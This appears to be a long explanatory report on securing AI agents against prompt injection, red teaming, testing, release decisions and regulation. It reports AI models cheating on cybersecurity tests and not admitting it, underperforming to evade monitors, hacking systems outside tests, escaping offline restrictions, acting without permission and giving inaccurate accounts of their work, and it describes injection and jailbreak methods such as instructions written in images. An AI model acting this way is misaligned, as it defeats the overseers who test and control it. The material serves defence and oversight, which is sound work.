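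These results are weak evidence that Progent can withstand a skilled attacker. The team used only one small model and eight user tasks from each workplace. Its adaptive attack may also have been poor. On average, that attack did worse than the standard one, perhaps because the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools for agents on the same principle, and their paper is not peer-reviewed.

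Ma and colleagues provide some independent support. Their program repeatedly rewrites an injected instruction and uses only whether each version succeeds as feedback, as a real outsider might. They tested it against five defences that had stopped almost all fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, and it got past all of them except Progent. For example, the success rate of attacks on the filter PIGuard rose from 0% to 28%.

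They also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the text determine the action, as in "do what this email asks". An agent cannot settle on a plan before reading the email if the plan is supposed to come from the email. Operators can avoid some of this risk by giving staff specific commands, such as "add this meeting to my calendar", instead of a free-text box.

### Redesigning the procurement agent

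The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement agent shows the risk of relying on a model to behave as intended. An attacker can exploit the agent's broad access through a minor tool. The organisation reviews that access only once, when it installs the agent, and over time other agents start to act on the agent's output without checking it.

Suppose the tool tracks parcels and, for one delivery, returns a note saying that the supplier has a new bank account and that an invoice for £48,000 is overdue. The agent changes the contract and approves the invoice. The payment system pays because it trusts the agent. The log shows an approved payment by an authorised agent, so nobody investigates until the real supplier complains.

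The six agencies recommend separate roles, narrow and temporary permissions, a fresh check for every request, and human approval for actions with serious consequences. An agency could combine these measures as follows:

- **Reading.** One model reads invoices, emails and the output of the parcel tool. It has no tools, and returns only a supplier number, an order number and an amount.
- **Matching.** Ordinary code compares these details with the purchase order and with the warehouse's own record of the delivery.
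- **Paying.** A separate component can pay only the accounts in the supplier register. For each payment it receives a new credential that expires within minutes.
- **Checking.** A central policy service examines every payment request, including which component sent it and whether the order is still open. No payment can go through by another route.
- **Approving.** A finance officer approves any payment over £2,000. The officer also approves any change of bank details, after phoning the supplier on the number already on file.

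No model can change the register, the contracts, the logs or its own permissions. As the agencies advise, the system's designers decide which actions need approval, so an attacker cannot get the agent to skip approval by claiming that a payment is urgent.

The policy service has to check every request because permissions go out of date. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer-support agent stores the permissions it received at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling tool uses those stored permissions to reach customers' accounts, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

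The £48,000 attack now fails at several points. The reading model's output has no field for a new bank account. The matching code rejects an invoice without a purchase order, and the finance officer would see any payment of that size. If the attacker finds a genuine open order, the money still goes to the genuine supplier.

A deceived model could still report the wrong amount on a small invoice, so the agency might pay a real supplier too much or too little. If the payment component also limits unapproved payments to £10,000 a day, the agency can lose no more than that in a day this way, however persuasive the attacker's text is. That limit depends on the register and the policy service being secure, because an attacker who can break into the register doesn't need to deceive a model.

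Unlike the old system, the new one cannot negotiate a discount or deal with a supplier's unusual request, and staff have to handle every invoice that doesn't match. Since the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, a cautious organisation might go further and let the system prepare payments but not make them.

### Models in control networks

In operational technology, the boundary can be part of the network. In their guidance, CISA and eight other agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the model and the model has no permanent connection back. The control network pushes its readings to an outside server, which records what passes through. Where data has to reach the business network, the agencies recommend one-way transfer. A data diode can enforce this because its hardware carries signals in only one direction.

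An attacker who takes over the model can then see the plant's data but has no connection for sending commands to its pumps. If the model instead logged in to the control network to collect the readings, the attacker might be able to send commands over that connection.

Some new industrial devices have AI built in and may need the internet to work. The agencies suggest asking vendors whether a product can run on site without a constant connection, and whether the operator can turn off its AI features.

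A one-way network can keep the model from sending commands to the control system, but an engineer can still read a bad recommendation and type it in. The agencies therefore suggest handling the model's recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

They are more cautious about models that control equipment directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. They advise limiting such control unless a person is involved, and setting safety thresholds at which a person must step in.

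A hypothetical water company wants a model to decide when to pump water into a storage tank, so that the pumps run mostly when electricity is cheap. The company starts by letting the model advise its engineers. If it later lets the model run the pumps, it can program the pump controller to accept a command only if the tank will stay between 50% and 95% full and the pumps will not start more than four times an hour. The controller takes the water level from a sensor that the model cannot alter.

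The company also keeps its old method, which starts the pumps when the tank falls to 70% and stops them at 90%. The controller returns to that method if the model sends a forbidden command or sends nothing for ten minutes. An engineer can run the pumps by hand. The agencies want operators' safety and emergency procedures to cover these failures, including how to bypass or replace the model.

The company has to test the old method regularly, or it may not work when needed. An attacker might also be able to force the controller back to the old method at will by making the model send nonsense, so the plant has to be able to run on that method for weeks. For the water company, this would only raise the electricity bill. If a plant has no conventional method that can run the process safely, its operator can't turn the model off, and should probably not have put it in control.

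### Approval fatigue and the work of writing rules

Designers often ask a person to decide uncertain cases. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even a careful person can miss some attacks, such as an email in which the model has hidden confidential information in invisible characters.

Suppose a finance officer approves 200 requests a day and one request in 20,000 is malicious. The officer sees a malicious request about once every 100 working days, and on all the other days approving everything is the right decision. Few people would stay alert. An officer with five requests a day has time to phone the supplier, but the system then has to handle the other 195 without the officer's review. The approval screen should take the supplier's name and account from the register rather than from the model's summary, because a deceived model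 could write a reassuring one.

Agents that ask for confirmation also finish less work. In *AgentDyn*, agents often stopped to ask the user before actions such as requesting a one-time passcode by email and did not continue, so they completed far fewer tasks. A real user might have answered, but only if they were available at the time.

Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date, since each new tool or type of purchase may need another one. Staff will look for ways around the system if the rules are too strict, but loose rules leave gaps that attackers will find. Progent and CaMeLoT both use language models to help write rules. This saves work but gives an attacker a reason to target the model that writes them, as Narisetty and colleagues did. It would be safer to have a person review the rules and to lock them before the agent reads any outside text.

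The rules also depend on correct labels. Most of these designs label whatever the user types as trusted, so if a user pastes in text from a malicious website, the system treats that text as the user's own instruction.

### Wrong answers that break no rule

Controls on a model's actions do little about false information. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks whose only result is misleading text. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add another action, but it can change the schedule that the boss receives, even though every tool call is exactly what the user asked for. Likewise, a summary of a safety report can omit the most serious finding while every tool call is as requested, and the only protection is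 for someone to read the original.

The water company has a similar problem with its pumps. An attacker who deceives the model could keep the tank at 51% every afternoon. The controller would accept every command, although the town would have less water in reserve if a main burst or a large fire broke out. Raising the lower limit to 70% would prevent this, but the model would have little more freedom than the old method, and the company would lose most of the electricity savings it bought the model for.

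## Testing a system and deciding whether to release it

The code that limits what a deceived model can do may contain mistakes too. A developer may forget to route one type of payload through the policy service, or mark a data source as trusted when outsiders can write to it. Even an organisation with no legal duty to test can look for such mistakes by attacking its own system before release, and then decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

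### The order of work

An agency that has built the redesigned procurement system, in which one model reads invoices and ordinary code controls payments, could test it in six steps:

1. Define the attacker. The agency lists who might attack, what they can reach and what they would want. A dishonest supplier can send any invoice, for example, while an intruder in the parcel-tracking tool can change what the tool reports.
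2. Test the ordinary software, including the servers, the login system, the library that opens invoice files and the policy service.
3. Red-team the model, then the whole application.
4. Fix the flaws, in code outside the model where possible.
5. Retest with the old attacks and with new ones, and check that the system still does its ordinary work.
6. Decide on release, using limits that the agency wrote down before testing began.

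Testing starts with the ordinary software because its flaws are easier to find and fix, and because one of them may let an attacker bypass the model. If a crafted PDF can take over the server that reads invoices, the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model. The agency should set its limits for acceptable test results early because a team with a launch date can usually find reasons to excuse a bad result.

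### Red teaming at Microsoft

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had attacked more than 100 products that use generative AI by October 2024. The team only looks for weaknesses and leaves the repairs to the product teams.

The red team starts from the harm an attack could do and works backwards to the ways of causing it. It asks what the system can do and where people will use it. A model that summarises patient records needs much more testing than the same model in a tool for writing stories. The model's abilities also affect the choice of attacks. A larger model may easily read instructions hidden in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, but a small model may be unable to, in which case testers would waste their time trying this attack.

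Many researchers study attacks that use full access to a model to calculate the most effective change to an input. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often work as well or better. For example, one model that accepts text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the team wrote the instructions across a picture.

The most effective attacks often combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the team discovered the names of a product's internal functions by writing prompts in a language that is rare in training data. It then planted instructions that made the model write a program using those functions, and ran the program to extract private data. Testers who looked only at the model's answers would have missed the theft.

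Another operation involved a vulnerability in a video-processing product's software rather than in its model. The product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video library, and an attacker could have uploaded a crafted file to reach systems inside the company's network. The developers updated the library and isolated it from the network. Lai and Spring want AI developers to deal with ordinary software vulnerabilities like this one first.

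Microsoft's team uses a free program called PyRIT to generate variations on an attack, send them and score the answers. Automation lets testers repeat an attack enough times to estimate how often it works. A language model can judge simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but the team found this less reliable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, so the team calls in experts for those.

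Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of red-team attacks and repairs until the system withstands a wide range of attacks, but say the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". Their aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. They expect prompt injection eventually to become like the buffer overflow, which layered defences and secure design have largely contained but not eliminated. This seems optimistic, because Android's memory-safety flaws became much rarer through Google's adoption of a language that excludes most of them, and nobody has an equivalent for prompts.

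The paper is Microsoft's account of its own practice and gives no figure for the serious flaws the red team missed. "Red teaming" can range from an afternoon of hostile questions to months of expert work. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". A buyer whose vendor claims to have red-teamed a product should ask who attacked it, what access they had, how long they spent and which findings the vendor left unfixed.

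### What a clean result proves

Suppose that testers send the procurement system 3,000 malicious invoices and none causes a wrong payment. By the same rule that operators can use to check a fix, the failure rate is then below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence, provided that the trials are independent. A few failures raise the limit:

| Failures in 3,000 independent trials | Upper limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence |
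|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.57% |

Even a failure rate just under 0.1% can be a serious risk if an attacker is able to try hundreds of times.

The limit also depends on how the testers produced the invoices and scored the results. If they wrote 100 versions of each of 30 tricks, and each trick either always works or never does, the tests amount to only 30 trials and the upper limit is about 9.5%. If the program that checks the results misses half of all failures, the limit for a clean result doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

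More importantly, the figure covers only attacks like those the testers tried. A real attacker may look for an attack outside the testers' collection rather than pick one from it at random. The adaptive attacks that defeated a dozen published defences worked this way. Sending another 30,000 invoices of the same kinds would lower the calculated limit to 0.01%, but the testers would learn nothing about a new kind of attack.

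Once developers have repaired the system against particular invoices, a clean result on those invoices shows that the repair worked on them, but not how the system would handle others. Testers should therefore keep some attacks secret from the developers and write new ones for each round.

A capable model may cheat on a test, which can make it look more capable than it is. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five leading models in one set of cybersecurity tests sometimes cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Cheating included looking up answers online and attacking systems outside the task. When asked afterwards, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time, so testers have to check the record of what the models did.

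A model might also perform below its ability in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. This weakens any conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability because it didn't display one in testing, although it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra underperforms unprompted.

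The agency's report should therefore describe the attacks as well as count them. "No wrong payments in 3,000 trials of 30 kinds of forged invoice, by testers who knew the design" is much more informative than "passed red teaming".

### Certified robustness

For some classifiers, a mathematical guarantee can replace testing against a sample of attacks. The guarantee covers every alteration of an input up to a certain size, including alterations that no tester thought of. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a guarantee for a method that works with large image classifiers.

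Randomised smoothing makes many copies of a photograph and adds different random noise to each. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer. If nearly all the copies get the same label, altering the photograph slightly cannot change the answer.

The size of an alteration here is its Euclidean length. One squares the change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If a noisy copy gets the top label with probability at least p, and p is more than one half, the answer cannot change for any alteration shorter than

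R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a round cloud of points with the photograph at its centre. The worst case for the defender is a classifier that divides the space of images with a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. If 90% of the cloud is on the correct side, the centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary. The correct label keeps its majority until the attacker moves the centre to the boundary.

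With noise of 0.5 and p of at least 90%, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Nobody can measure p exactly, so the defender estimates a lower bound by counting how many copies get the same label. For example, if 920 out of 1,000 do, the defender can be more than 95% confident that p is above 90%. The certificate then has a less than 5% chance of being wrong.

A certified radius of 0.64 is very small for a photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 colour values. An attacker who changes them all equally stays within the radius only if each change is at most 0.64 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.00165, which is 0.42 of a step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Image files store whole steps, so changing every value by even one step falls outside the guarantee. The attacks that Xie and colleagues used in adversarial training could change every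 value by 16 steps, which is about 38 times the certified radius.

An attacker can also concentrate the change in one place. Repainting a 20 × 20 pixel square from black to white is an alteration of about 35, so this certificate gives no guarantee against a sticker on a road sign.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but hides more of the picture. At 0.5, the noise already has a standard deviation of half the full brightness range. Using more copies improves the estimate of p only slightly. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the lower bound on p would be 99.7% and the radius 1.37, still less than one step per value. The operator also has to run the classifier 1,000 times for each photograph.

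Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images in ImageNet, a large standard collection, against alterations shorter than 0.5. The classifier labelled those images correctly, and no alteration below that length could change the label. For the other 51%, the label was wrong or the guarantee did not cover all alterations below that length. At the time, nobody had shown that any other certified defence was feasible on ImageNet.

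Their formula is the best possible for this kind of noise when the defender knows only how the copies voted, so later researchers had to train classifiers that cope better with noise, or change the noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes noise that gives more protection in some directions than in others, and several results showing the method's limits.

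In 2026 these guarantees still best suit narrow components whose inputs an attacker can alter only slightly. They hold even for a classifier with a hidden backdoor, as long as the trigger is smaller than the radius. They help little against prompt injection, because an attacker who writes an email chooses every word and need not stay close to a harmless original. In its public summaries of the tests on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI relies on refusal rates, red teaming and monitoring, and mentions no certificate of this kind.

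### Securing the test environment

During 2026, models being tested at several organisations reached systems outside the test. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into companies over the summer. The most serious case was the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI discovered only a week later, according to Fortune (2026).

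AISI gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity test so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. It resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October.

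A test environment needs its own security work before the red team starts. The procurement agency should test a copy of its system with invented suppliers, temporary passwords and a simulated bank that cannot move money. The copy should not be able to email anyone outside the test. It still needs realistic versions of these services, because testers cannot find a flaw in the bank connection if the copy omits it.

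OpenAI has gone further since the Hugging Face incident. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company says it now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It disconnects whole computer clusters from the internet and has its strongest models try to escape. It also monitors the models, because the incident showed that isolation alone could not be relied on to contain them.

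Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI told staff to pause suspicious activity if they could not identify an alarm as false within 30 minutes. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing it covered. On 20 September a model in training got past restrictions meant to keep it offline. The monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. An automatic stop would have been faster, but automatic stops would also interrupt some harmless runs.

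### Government testing before release

The main US body for testing commercial models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements and had renegotiated them. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

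Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Testing without the safeguards shows what the model could do if an attacker got past them. An agency cannot use such a test to approve its own application, because the test does not measure how well the finished product would resist an attack.

CAISI cannot block a model's release. Developers take part voluntarily, and in May the centre had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

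Executive Order 14409 added a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials measure models against classified benchmarks, and participating developers are asked to give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners", who include infrastructure companies. The director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider could catch an error. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres and public criteria for choosing the trusted partners.

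Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August. CBS News reported the following month, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that the government had not published it. A buyer who cannot see even the general method has little idea what participation in the scheme is worth, although there may be good reasons to keep the test questions themselves secret, since developers could train models on them.

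AISI does similar work in Britain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta give it access to their models before release, and it reports weaknesses so that they can improve their safeguards. It does not approve or ban models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

AISI's findings give buyers good reason to be cautious. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that in tests on 22 unnamed models, 1.8 million attempts to get past safeguards produced more than 62,000 harmful responses, and every model was vulnerable. That is about one success in 29 attempts. The models date from when OpenAI's o1 was new, so the rate is not a guide to current models. It also doesn't measure the risk to a particular agency, whose attackers may want something different.

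### The release of GPT-6 Astra

CAISI and AISI leave the decision on release to the vendor. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees their decision.

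A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives that possibility and the Hugging Face incident as the company's reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

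OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material before, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a protected web browser and, separately, went from an ordinary user account to full control of an operating system.

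OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards could contain these abilities. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. It did not refuse the remaining one in 12 or so, and OpenAI relies on separate classifiers and account monitoring to catch those.

The company also tested whether Astra would attack nearby systems instead of solving a difficult assigned task, as its agents had done in July. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests, so readers cannot tell how low Astra's true rate might be. If there were 50 independent tests, a true rate of almost 6% would still be plausible.

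A different test was less reassuring. Mint reports that AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in a simulation. Both findings may be correct, because the tests used different settings and gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. A clean result in one setting can show little about how a model will behave in another.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with restrictions. It planned to give access for advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers and later to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The broadly available version has stricter safeguards, which OpenAI warned may mistake legitimate activity for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also monitors the model whenever it uses tools and can stop a task automatically.

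Staged access gives a vendor time to fix flaws while few people can exploit them, and a vendor that hosts the model can withdraw access if something goes wrong. But trusted testers don't represent hostile users well, so a first month with few problems is weak evidence that wider release will be safe. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. The company still considered the safeguards sufficient, and outsiders have to rely largely on its judgement.

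### GPT-6.1 Astra and safety cases

In late September, however, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

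Jain described a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Mint explains that developers want a model to persist when a task gets difficult, but a more persistent model may also be more willing to exceed its authority. Rules outside the model, like those in the procurement system, could contain some of this risk. But OpenAI was preparing to put the model into general-purpose products, where nobody can write precise rules for every task, so the model's own behaviour mattered more.

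On the day the decision became public, OpenAI also proposed stricter checks before training. Its statement draws on the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A safety case must connect each claim to its evidence, instead of listing test results and leaving readers to decide what they prove. Critics can then challenge a particular step in the argument.

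OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any advanced reinforcement-learning run continues. These would have to cover the risk from training itself, since a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

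*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives more detail. A colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case would write a dissenting report, and the training team would have to answer it. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. Training would stop automatically if staff did not respond to a priority alarm in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its conclusions.

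The dissenting report is a particularly useful idea because people who have worked on a system for months tend to see the evidence in its favour. But everyone with a veto would work for OpenAI. By 18 November the company said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before each new stage of development. It also listed GPT-6.1 Astra among the models it was holding back.

Some former employees doubt that better procedures are enough. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, has left the company. In October he argued that it moves from launch to launch with too little room for care. He wants AI companies to build in redundancy, as nuclear power plants do, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

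Outside evaluators could provide a more independent check. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give them more access. A few weeks later, three dismissed safety employees alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this, saying that the employees mishandled sensitive information and that its promise stands, KJZZ reports. The dispute matters to buyers because they have few ways to check a vendor's claims other than outside evaluation, though it does not show whether OpenAI's models are safe.

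### An operator's decision

After a vendor releases a model, an agency still has to decide whether to put its own application into service, because the vendor has not tested the model with the agency's supplier register, payment rules or staff habits.

Suppose the procurement agency sets three limits before testing. No attack may cause a payment to an account outside the register. Tests must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks change the amount of a payment. The system must also handle at least 90% of genuine invoices without help.

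In 3,000 trials, no payment goes to an outside account, but 45 invoices cause the system to pay the wrong amount, so it fails the second limit. Nearly all 45 are scanned documents with small print over the total, so the engineers decide to send every scanned invoice to a clerk. The testers then write 3,000 new attacks. Six succeed, which puts the failure rate for attacks of these kinds below about 0.4%. The system still handles 92% of genuine invoices.

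The agency could now release the system in stages. For the first two months, the system would prepare payments and a clerk would make them, so that staff could compare its work with their own. It would then pay invoices of up to £500, and later up to £2,000, the threshold for a finance officer's approval. The daily limit of £10,000 on unapproved payments would apply throughout.

The finance director, who would have to explain a loss, signs the decision and records the remaining risk of wrong amounts. The director also lists the events that reopen the decision, such as a new version of the model, a new tool or a single payment to an account outside the register. If the vendor changes the model, the agency's clerks go back to making the payments until the testers have attacked the new version.

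## Which security practices are required by law or contract

In the procurement example, the finance director signs for the remaining risk because the agency chose that procedure, but in a US federal agency a senior official must accept the risk in writing before an information system goes into operation. Most other steps in the example, such as red-teaming the application or keeping the model away from the supplier register, were not compulsory anywhere in December 2026.

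A law binds everyone it covers, and a regulator can usually fine those who break it. A purchasing condition binds only suppliers that want the contract. A technical standard describes how to do something but has no force until a law or contract refers to it. A voluntary promise is backed only by the reputation of whoever made it.

| Force | Measure, and who must act | Before release or use | Afterwards | Penalty | December 2026 |
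|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act: makers of high-risk systems | Make the system resist attacks such as data poisoning | Monitor it and report serious incidents | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Law | EU Cyber Resilience Act: makers of software and connected devices | Secure default settings, no known exploitable vulnerabilities | Security updates, usually for at least five years | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | Reporting duties in force, the rest from December 2027 |
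| Law | EU NIS2 directive: operators of essential services | Manage security risks, including those from suppliers | Give a first warning of significant incidents within 24 hours | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, or more if a country chooses | In force through national laws |
| Law | UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill: essential services, data centres, IT providers | Take security measures | Report serious attacks within 24 hours | Tougher fines than now | Not yet passed |
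| Law | NERC standards: North American grid operators | Control access, test changes, check suppliers | Evaluate patches at least every 35 days | In the US, over $1.5 million a day per violation | In force |
| Government order | M-25-21: US federal agencies | Test and assess high-impact uses | Monitor them | The agency must stop using the system | In force |
| Purchasing condition | M-25-22: US agencies and their AI vendors | Agree terms on data, testing and monitoring | Allow monitoring, give notice of new AI features | Contract remedies | In force |
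| Purchasing condition | Software attestation: vendors to US agencies | Declare that development followed secure practices | Keep the declaration true | Possible fraud claim if it is false | Each agency decides |
| Purchasing condition | US defence authorisation act for 2026: defence contractors | Meet AI security rules that the department has to write | The same | Contract remedies | Depends on the department's rules |
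| Standard | ETSI EN 304 223 and NIST's AI guidance: anyone who adopts them | Design, supply and testing measures | Monitoring and updates | None | Voluntary |
| Promise | UK AI security code, US model-access scheme, September 2026 accord | Varies | Varies | None | Voluntary |

### The EU's two product laws

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its security duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems. Article 15 requires these systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Unusually for a law, it names attacks on machine learning. Where appropriate, makers must take measures to prevent and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

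Article 15 doesn't specify figures, such as how many adversarial examples a classifier must withstand, so makers need a technical standard to interpret "appropriate". Once the EU publishes a standard's reference in the *Official Journal*, a maker that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply. According to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026), the first such standard for the AI Act appeared on 19 October 2026, but it covers quality management under Article 17. More than two years after the act's adoption, makers therefore still had no officially recognised method of showing that a model was secure enough.

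Late standards were a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the dates when it took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems in listed areas, including critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in certain products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys, has until 2 August 2028.

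A system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Under the 2024 text, systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. A vendor can therefore avoid Article 15 for years by selling early, which is a poor incentive in a law meant to improve design.

The act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models started earlier, in August 2025. Developers of these models must carry out adversarial testing and protect the models from theft and tampering. An agency that builds an application on such a model does not have these duties.

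The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, and requires makers to design them securely and fix flaws after sale. Before a sale, the maker must assess the risks, choose secure default settings, limit the points an attacker can reach, and remove any known exploitable vulnerability. After the sale, the maker must fix flaws for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be used for less time. The maker also needs a policy for coordinated disclosure and a contact address where outsiders can report flaws. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. The other duties start on 11 December 2027.

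The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities is hard to apply to language models, because every vendor knows that prompt injection sometimes works. But the act counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions. The maker of an invoice reader could argue that a successful injection is harmless if the model can only fill in three fields for ordinary code to check. That argument would be much harder to make for an agent with full access to a mailbox. If regulators accept this reading, makers that limit what a model can do will find it easier to comply, but regulators won't have to decide until the ban applies.

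A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so the maker doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. Services that run entirely on a vendor's servers often fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so a hosted model may face lighter product rules than one the operator installs.

### Britain's voluntary code and unfinished bill

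Britain started with a voluntary code. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed basing the code on the 2023 Guidelines and then having a standards body develop it into a global standard. The government published the finished Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, along with an implementation guide particularly for small and medium-sized organisations. The code has 13 principles in five phases and divides the work mainly between developers and system operators, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new code* (2025).

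The law firm Ashurst explains that the code, like the Guidelines, asks developers to issue security updates and to test a major update as a new version. Operators should monitor their systems for both sudden and gradual changes in behavior.

ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. NCSC's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard* describes further consultation to align the standard with the EU AI Act. Following EN 304 223 does not give a maker the AI Act's presumption of compliance, but a buyer in any country can write the standard into a contract. A roads agency, for example, could use it to require evidence from a supplier instead of drafting its own list of demands.

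When the code came out, a minister also promised the UK Parliament binding requirements for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI systems. No such law had followed by October 2026, when Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, described the government's new plans in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). He announced more use of AI to find flaws in government systems, work on responding to incidents involving agents, and possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but his statement imposed no new duty on model developers.

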